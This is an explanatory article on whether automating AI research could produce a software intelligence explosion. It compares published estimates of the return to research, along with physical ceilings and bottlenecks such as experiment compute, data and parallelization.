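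None of these delays is fixed. A loop with a short delay can produce AI that finds ways to shorten the others, and Forethought expects developers to work on this. It uses fruit flies as a rough guide to the physical limit, because their populations, and so the number of fly brains, can double in days. A factory for general-purpose chips may never copy itself that fast, since fly brains cannot run arbitrary software, but evolution did not select for building computers as quickly as possible either. Forethought concludes that effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in the early 2020s. Ord's floor would still apply, but far below today's generation times.

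One of the delays, the length of training runs, has so far grown rather than shrunk. Epoch AI estimates that runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, although it expects this to stop by around 2027.

### Where the ceilings come from

The derivations are in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note. They cover only what physics and engineering might allow, leaving out regulation and other human constraints.

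Comparing AI training with human learning gives a first estimate of how far software can improve. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computing operations. Forethought assumes that an AI at the level of top human experts will initially need about 10^29 operations of training, a figure it gets by projecting the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 one step further. If an operation in the AI is as useful as one in the brain, training could become 10^5 times as efficient just by matching human learning.

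The brain is probably not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor quality, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought estimates the further room for improvement at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is therefore 9 to 15, and 12 is the midpoint. An AI that matched top experts after 10^27 operations would lower the whole range by two orders of magnitude. Improvements other than training efficiency would raise it.

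The estimate for chips has a firmer basis. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, which allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. A simple operation on 8-bit numbers erases roughly ten bits, so a chip could do at most about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13, which leaves a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Only about two of these are available with the present kind of chip, and the rest would need technology that nobody has built yet. The limit might be too low, because it does not apply to reversible computing, in which operations erase no information.

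Energy limits how far chip production can grow. Forethought estimated that AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another factor of a billion. The calculation assumes industry can make as many chips as it can power, so it gives an upper limit on production, not an estimate of what anyone would build.

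Forethought also converts these figures into capability gains. Recently, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an advance comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. At that rate, software would provide about four such advances, chip technology two more, and chip production between two and five. This assumes that the rate holds far outside the observed range.

An explosion could end well before reaching any of these limits. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the best that neural networks can do, the best that silicon can do, and gaps in the training data. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. AI might keep improving at these tasks but level off at work that is hard to grade, and additional effective compute would not necessarily help.

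### How delays and ceilings work together

Twelve orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings. Software would take 15 years to reach its ceiling at one doubling every 4.5 months, or ten years at one every three months. In the three-month column of the forecast table, where the gains grow, it would take just over three years, about as long as it might take to build a chip factory.

If growth accelerates as in that column, uncertainty about the ceiling changes the date software reaches it by only a few months. Software would pass 9 orders of magnitude shortly before the end of the third year and 15 about three months after that year ends. If efficiency instead doubled steadily every three months, reaching the ceiling would take between 7.5 and 12.5 years. In both cases, the ceiling makes a millionfold difference to how efficient software finally becomes. The return to research would fall as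 software improved, so the last few orders of magnitude would take longer than these figures imply.

Forethought describes three ways the loops could follow one another. In its gradual scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate together, and growth speeds up only once robots are building chip factories. Long delays keep progress at about its 2020–2024 pace at first, but high ceilings allow it to become extremely fast later. In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and a lull follows before the hardware loops accelerate. In the rapid scenario, software gains at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip design and factory building so much that the hardware loops take over before software has noticeably slowed.

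## How strong the software loop is

In the rapid scenario, software progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. This can happen only while r, the return to research, stays above 1. No one has yet observed a fully automated software loop, so researchers estimate r from years when people did the work, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

### How two growth rates give r

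In the Jones equation, more research effort raises the growth rate of efficiency, and every gain in efficiency lowers it. If the rate has stayed constant for years, the two effects must have cancelled out:

λ × (growth of effort) = β × (growth of efficiency)

So r, which is λ/β, equals the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, with both counted in doublings per year.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year. Tripling is 1.58 doublings, so r = 1.58/1.58 = 1, which is the threshold. They also list an estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that efficiency grew tenfold a year. Tenfold growth is 3.32 doublings, so r would be 3.32/1.58, or about 2.1. The table shows what each estimate they list would imply if effort tripled every year and λ were 1. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in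 which a language model learns to predict text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 | 3.3 times |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5× | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.0 | the same |
| All software improvements | 3.5× | 1.14 | 0.92 times |
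| All software improvements, 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 | 0.70 times |

Developers have published little about the computing power behind models released since 2024, so outsiders cannot easily narrow this range.

The growth of effort is also uncertain. Research effort includes people, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues would weight each by its share of spending. AI companies do not publish those shares. If effort had doubled every year rather than tripled, r would be 1.6 instead of 1.

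Errors of this size can reverse a conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much research effort rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of capability that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. With r = 1, progress accelerates by itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Their rough estimate is 9%, which is not enough. With r = 2.1, the requirement would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough.

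### Estimates from chess, image recognition and language models

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has an unusually clear record of progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measured how much less computing power its newer versions need to play as well as older ones. It put the return at 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12 according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

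Even here it is hard to say what counts as research effort. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks, a technique from outside computer chess. One could count only the people working on leading chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a small base, which makes r look lower. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

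*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, summarises their results across several kinds of software as a return of 1.25.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, expresses the threshold in terms of the work needed to double efficiency. Each doubling also doubles the AI workforce that the same chips can run, so progress accelerates if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. The value of r is 0.63 if the work triples with each doubling and 1.7 if it grows by half.

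Eth and Davidson start their estimate from Epoch AI's figures for several fields, which range from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with 1.4 for image recognition. They raise the figure by up to a factor of two for improvements made after pretraining, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because computing power was growing throughout the period of the data. All these adjustments are judgements, and the final range runs from half the threshold to twice it.

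*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

Automation can compress progress into less time even with r below 1, because it also makes progress faster at the start. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles every six months under human researchers. If automation cuts the first doubling to one month, five doublings take about ten months instead of two and a half years, even with r = 0.7.

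Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort in two ways. Counting published papers gave returns of 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. The second measure combined growth in OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power, which have risen about 2.3-fold and 3.7-fold a year since November 2022. Computing power received two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. With efficiency tripling each year, this gives a return of about 0.96 for language models, about half the estimate from papers.

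Both measures have gaps. A count of papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which computer vision researchers developed to link the layers of a neural network. A count of OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out what the company learned from outsiders. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than AI companies, so including it would raise r. But methods developed on small academic budgets may be less useful for the largest models.

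| Estimate | Software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, staff and computing power | Language models | 0.96 | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | – |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, papers | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, papers | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
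| Forethought, chips fixed | Several fields | – | 0.5–2 |

The estimates for image recognition agree fairly well, but they probably rest on much the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence.

### Why AI researchers may differ from human ones

Knowing r precisely for human researchers would still leave the effect of automation uncertain, because only the ratio of λ to β, which is r, can be estimated from steady growth. *GATE* uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, which gives r = 1.25. Setting λ = 1 and β = 0.8 gives the same r and fits the same history of steady growth. But if automation multiplied research effort by 1,000 overnight, progress would become 1,000 times as fast with λ = 1 and only 16 times as fast with λ = 0.4. Each later doubling would then be 13% shorter than the one before with λ = 1, and 5% shorter with λ = 0.4.

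Economists developed the Jones equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but automation could raise research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which implies that enough of them could make unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

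AI workers might also be more useful than the human record suggests. When a company doubles its staff in a year, the new people may be less productive than those already there. Headcount would then overstate the growth in effort, and estimates based on it would understate r. Copies of an AI system, by contrast, are all equally able. It is also unclear how many ordinary researchers one much more intelligent AI researcher is worth.

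Most of the studies also track the computing power needed to train a model, not to run one. Forethought assumes that efficiency has improved at roughly the same rate for both.

### Capability and efficiency as separate requirements

In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could do anything a strong one can.

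Tadepalli's model avoids this by dividing AI research into tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. Capability gains raise α, while efficiency gains raise the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Getting better at one of those tasks also counts as an efficiency gain, because the model treats better work as equivalent to the same work done with less computing power.

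The tasks are complements, which means that plenty of work on one cannot fully make up for too little work on another. The parameter σ (sigma) measures how far it can, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. At σ = 0 it cannot do so at all. Two limits then apply to total research effort, measured as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone:

effort ≤ 1 + X

effort ≤ (1/(1−α))^(1/(1−σ))

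Here X is the labour that AI supplies, as a multiple of human labour. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and supplies nine times as much labour as people do, effort is 10. If AI then learns the remaining tasks, effort stays at 10, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. If instead AI labour becomes unlimited but people still have to do the last 10% of tasks, effort can rise to at most about 370. With σ = 0, it would stay at 10.

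Neither kind of progress can therefore replace the other. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that only people can do eventually set the pace, which economists call a Baumol effect. With capability gains alone, the AI workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. A software intelligence explosion requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

efficiency return = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of effort)

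capability return = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / ((1−σ) × growth of effort)

In the long run, the smaller return determines whether progress accelerates.

Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates of efficiency growth. The most relevant one, which gets half the weight, tracks the computing power that openly available models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. That requirement has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The other three estimates measure training efficiency and share the remaining weight equally. The average is about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the efficiency return is 1.07.

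This result is sensitive to the weights. Weighting all four estimates equally would give a return of 0.92. The science-test estimate alone would give 1.36, and the lowest estimate, which includes only improvements that help models of every size equally, would give about 0.1.

The capability return is more complicated to estimate, because nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. Tadepalli uses the time people took on METR's test tasks to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60%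 of the remaining work. The capability return comes to 3.45, well above the threshold.

Only 15 of the test tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5, so the estimate for long projects is an extrapolation. If long tasks make up as much of the work as in Tadepalli's most pessimistic estimate, the return falls to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead has nearly the same effect. With both changes, the return would be about 0.5.

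Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with input values drawn at random from their plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs exactly. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

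The 49% is not a probability of an explosion, as Tadepalli also stresses. It is close to one half mainly because the central efficiency return is close to 1, and the weights that would lower that return to 0.92 would also lower the 49%.

The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and rules out AI taking over every research task. If AI did, the human bottleneck would disappear and the outcome would depend only on the efficiency return, which exceeded 1 in 56% of the simulations.

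### What the spread of estimates supports

The central estimates in the table of published values run from 0.83 to 1.89, and nearly all the ranges include 1, so they do not justify confidence that the software loop would accelerate on its own, or that it would not. This spread easily includes the value of about 1 in Davidson and colleagues' calibrated condition, at which slight help from the other loops is enough to produce acceleration.

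A forecast should therefore use a range of values on both sides of 1. Outcomes just above and just below this threshold look similar at first. Suppose again that the first doubling after full automation takes one month, that λ = 1 and that every gain feeds back immediately.

| Doublings of efficiency after | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Six months | 5.1 | 6 | 7.2 |
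| Twelve months | 8.7 | 12 | 21 |

For the first few months, the loop's initial speed matters more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. After a year, efficiency is several thousand times higher with r = 1.1 than with r = 0.9.

Most of the measured values come from years when computing power grew rapidly, but a software intelligence explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power for experiments accounts for two-thirds of research effort, their estimates should be divided by three, which would put them all below 1.

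## What can hold the software loop back

Dividing r by three, as Ho and Whitfill do, assumes that extra AI researchers can partly make up for missing computing power. The loop weakens very little if they can do so easily, but it stalls even when r is well above 1 if they cannot do so at all. How well they can substitute also matters for every other scarce input to AI research, from human judgement to training data.

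### Tasks that only people can do

The elasticity of substitution, θ (theta), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour, a company will use 2% more AI labour per employee when θ = 2, but only 0.5% more when θ = 0.5. Inputs are substitutes when θ is above 1, meaning that enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when θ is below 1, meaning that the scarcer input limits total output. The σ in Tadepalli's model is the same quantity.

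The earlier formula for effort, (AI labour)^f · (human labour)^(1−f), is the borderline case of θ = 1. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises effort by f%, however much AI labour there already is. When θ is below 1, this percentage, the weight of AI in research, falls as AI labour outgrows human labour. If AI does half of the tasks and θ = 0.5, then

effort = 4 / (1/X + 1/H)

weight of AI = 1 / (1 + X/H)

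where X is AI labour and H is human labour. The strength of the software loop is now r times the weight, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1 divided by the weight.

| AI labour per unit of human labour | Weight of AI | Effort (people alone = 1) | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 3.96 | 100 |

Increasing AI labour from nine units to 99 adds only 10% to research effort. Every published central estimate of r is below 2, so the loop would not accelerate even in the top row.

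In the table, however, AI's share of the tasks stays at half. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. To keep its weight at 0.5 in this example, AI would have to do 75% of the tasks by the time AI labour is nine times human labour, and 91% by the time it is 99 times human labour.

In Tadepalli's equations, with chips fixed and r above 1, acceleration requires the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink by more than (1−θ)/r percent for every 1% increase in AI labour. If θ = 0.5 and r is barely above 1, the share must fall by about 29% each time AI labour doubles. If r = 2, a fall of about 16% is enough. By Tadepalli's central estimate of the capability return, AI has been taking over tasks faster than acceleration requires.

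AI may still be unable to do some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues mention research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. If people always had to do 1% of the work, research effort could never exceed 10,000 times the human level with θ = 0.5, or 100 times with θ = 0. That 1% would limit how far the loop can go, but it would hardly slow the early stages.

### Computing power for experiments

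An AI system that could do every research task would still have to test its ideas, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows while this computing power stays the same.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate θ for research computing power and research labour. Its value changes the condition for acceleration on a fixed stock of chips:

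| θ | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's share of research effort > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

When θ is below 1, computing power limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress then accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one easier. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers could also have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Ho and Whitfill divide by three, which corresponds to the middle row with labour's share at one-third.

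Whitfill and Wu infer θ from how companies' purchases changed with prices. They have 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of computing power from rental rates for chips. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always one-third of the amount used for training, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

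They estimate θ in two ways. The first treats computing power as the input and gives 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace computing power. The second counts experiments close in size to the largest current models, because a result from a tiny model may not hold for a large one. It gives −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Random error does not explain the disagreement, since the estimates fall on opposite sides of 1 and each is more than two standard errors away from it.

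Estimates of whether computing power can substitute for researchers differ because they measure its price differently. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which means they were substituting it for labor. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to a researcher. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on computing power even as its price rose, which means they could not easily do without it.

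Each estimate has a weakness. If raw computing power were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not change the result, but it changes it completely. The estimate based on large experiments relies more heavily on the assumed ratio of one-third, which makes the number of those experiments constant by construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that implies a ratio of nine to one, though the two figures may define research differently. The results would not be affected if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but they would be if the true ratio changed over the decade. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

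Forethought responds to the bottleneck argument by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps if the size of a useful experiment stays the same. It doesn't help if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms improve training and research in the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments would still help. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, the chips for one large experiment could run a thousand tests. AI researchers could ease the bottleneck by making such predictions better than people do, provided that good ideas already look good in small tests.

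### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than half. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from all of them combined was only 7.9. The total stayed below 100 even when they included published estimates for improvements they had not tested.

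They then repeated the comparison at different sizes. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older neural network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a low level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text multiplies this by 3.7, and all the other improvements together multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale. For a training run of 10^16 operations, tiny by today's standards, the total might be only 20.

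The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), so the extrapolation is long. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But when they varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple example to show what this could mean for the software loop. In it, ability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, ability is 100. Doubling both raises it to 400, but doubling A alone leaves it at 100. A forecaster who had only seen years in which both doubled might credit one doubling of ability to compute and the other to algorithms. But with a fixed stock of chips, doubling the quality of the algorithms would not increase ability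 at all.

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson accepts that this problem "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, r would be half as large, and all the published central estimates would be below 1.

A fixed stock of chips limits progress less strictly than the min formula implies, because new ideas can still bring large gains. If someone had invented the Transformer when the chips of 2023 already existed, the 352-fold gain would have been available immediately. Fixed chips only stop old ideas from becoming more valuable as training runs grow. The loop would therefore have to keep producing designs as important as the Transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues found only two changes of this kind in eleven years.

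Finding better algorithms may also require large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm could even make small models worse and large ones better. No matter how many researchers there were, they would reject such an algorithm if they could test it only on small models.

The same work casts doubt on the efficiency figures behind r. Suppose a developer trains ever larger models using the same modern design. Their efficiency would seem to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but would not grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because the design has a constant twofold advantage over it. A high measured growth rate can therefore come from spending on chips, without any new discoveries.

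### Training runs and steps that must follow one another

Even with enough chips, a new generation of AI could take months to train. Forethought responds that better algorithms can also shorten training, so that each generation arrives sooner than the one before. But if efficiency doubles, a developer can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, not both.

Progress can still accelerate if the developer uses efficiency gains partly to shorten training runs and partly to improve the models. Suppose efficiency doubles in every round and the developer splits the gain evenly between speed and quality. Each run then takes 0.71 times as long as the last and gives the new model the equivalent of 1.41 times as much training. If the first run takes three months, the next three take 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Rounds can keep getting shorter until they approach the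 minimum length set by other steps.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) examines how many researchers can usefully work at once, a limit that the Jones equation leaves out. In Trammell's example, engineers try to double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. However many join the team, they need several rounds of designing, installing and testing changes, and no round can start until the previous one is finished.

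AI research has such steps too. Parts of a training run depend on the results of earlier parts, so more chips allow more runs side by side but do not make any single run instantaneous. Researchers cannot try every possibility at once, because even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. They also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

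Trammell therefore adds parallelization technology, meaning anything that lets more researchers work on a problem at once, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the available effort or the amount this technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. The table shows how this changes the results of the Jones equation if λ = 1, β = 0.5, the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months, and the limit applies from the start.

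| Growth in useful effort when efficiency doubles | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (no limit) | 0.71 times | 41 months |
| 1.68 times | 0.84 times | 75 months |
| 1.41 times | the same | never |

In all three rows, r is 2. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion in Trammell's model, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. The size of any delay depends on how quickly parallelization improves, which researchers have barely studied. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, then observing when adding agents stops helping.

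AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their work. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model share biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

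### Whether the progress came from data

Epoch AI notes that better data may account for most software progress. Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* by comparing Llama 2, a 2023 language model, with Qwen3, from 2025. The two have nearly the same design, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of artificial mathematics problems, computer code and multiple-choice questions resembling the tests used to compare models. Millidge offers this as a judgement from experience and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same computing power.

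Patel and Han (2026) ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combining seven model designs with seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, far less than the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

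Gundlach and colleagues leave much less for better data to explain. Their total falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and that gap includes better data and everything else they missed. But they measure how well a model predicts text, while Patel and Han use scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Carefully chosen data can improve a model's answers to test questions without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

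Both studies use small models. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, and an experiment with small models cannot measure that.

If much of the past progress came from data, the loop's future depends on where better data will come from. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same copy of the web, so better selection must eventually stop helping. But they report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's comment that automated researchers could try many selections and keep the best, which might make this kind of progress faster.

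Forethought considers whether training data could slow progress once AI becomes better than people at AI research. Until then, developers can improve the data by drawing on human knowledge, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. After that, AI has to create better examples than any that exist.

New techniques could also slow the loop. Today's AI understands the Transformer because people have written a vast number of articles, discussions and programs about it. A technique that AI had just invented would have no such literature, and AI needs many more examples than a person does to learn something new. An AI system could therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on techniques it invents. Forethought calls the effort needed to overcome this a paradigm tax.

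Forethought argues that data problems would slow an explosion but not prevent it, because they make every stage harder by about the same amount. Suppose successive doublings of efficiency would otherwise take 1, 0.9 and 0.81 months. If each takes 50% longer, the doublings take 1.5, 1.35 and 1.22 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

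This conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by 15% with each doubling, progress would slow down, with every doubling taking about 3.5% longer than the one before. Forethought's main reason for optimism is that setting a hard problem and checking the answer are easier than solving it, so AI can produce training material above its own level. This works well for mathematics and programming, but less well for a new model design, which AI may only be able to check with an expensive training run.

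### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of AI development much more than others, partly because some results are harder to check. For instance, AI can quickly test whether a program runs faster, but not whether a new architecture is better. The result could be a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the parts AI has not improved become the main limit.

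Suppose that building a model requires two processes and that their computing costs add up. Overall efficiency, A, then depends on the efficiencies of the two processes, A1 and A2:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If both processes use the same amount of resources at first and AI improves only the second, overall efficiency can at most double. Making the second process nine times as efficient raises overall efficiency to 1.8 times its original level, which is 80% of the possible gain. A further 1% improvement in the second process then raises overall efficiency by only 0.1%. When the second process is 99 times as efficient, overall efficiency is 1.98 times its original level, and another 1% improvement adds just 0.01%. These weights are the same as in the table for AI and human labour, because in both cases a part that does not improve limits the whole.

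While the spurt lasts, the software loop can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. A loop strength above 1 measured then would be correct but a poor predictor of the following year. How much a spurt can raise efficiency depends on the share of the cost that AI can reduce. If AI improves a part that initially accounts for 90% of the cost, overall efficiency can rise up to tenfold.

A spurt can also end because the part that is improving reaches its limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, software that uses only half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. To sustain the acceleration, AI would have to start improving the other parts before the easy gains run out.

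### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction author Naam (2026) combines several doubts about self-improvement into one argument. Naam expects very rapid AI progress but no sudden explosion, and calculates from current data that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself.

That gap is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found, although Naam links to their model. They estimate an effect of 9% where 15% is needed, which makes the loop only about 1.7 times too weak. But if fixed computing power for experiments cut r to a third of its value, the requirement would triple, and the loop would be five times too weak. So a gap at the lower end of Naam's range is plausible, but only if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

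Naam's figure also describes today's loop, in which people still do much of the research. In the simplest version of the task model, with θ = 1, the loop's strength is the automation share times r. If r is 1 and AI does between a tenth and a fifth of the work, the loop is five to ten times too weak, and automating the rest would bring it exactly to the threshold. A loop that is weak today could therefore still be strong after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues report that the effect of better AI on research has recently been growing.

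Naam also argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. r already accounts for both, so they are not a further reason for doubt. Resources that AI researchers cannot replace, such as chips for large experiments, are a separate constraint.

In September 2026, Naam saw no signs of runaway acceleration. In the models, a loop can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, so this observation is only weak evidence that the loop is still below it.

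Naam's claim that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest is more difficult to answer. The growth models use the share of research that AI can do as an input, and the best estimates of that share rely on tasks with clear goals. The test tasks behind Tadepalli's estimate took people less than a day, while a research project can take months, and its goal may change along the way. If AI takes over such projects much more slowly than the shorter tasks, the work left to people could hold back the loop even with plenty of chips and data.

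## The two chip loops: better chips and more chips

If software research is short of computing power for experiments, its pace depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled that year. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit.) According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The record for the largest single data centre, which Epoch AI also tracks, has grown faster, doubling every seven months.

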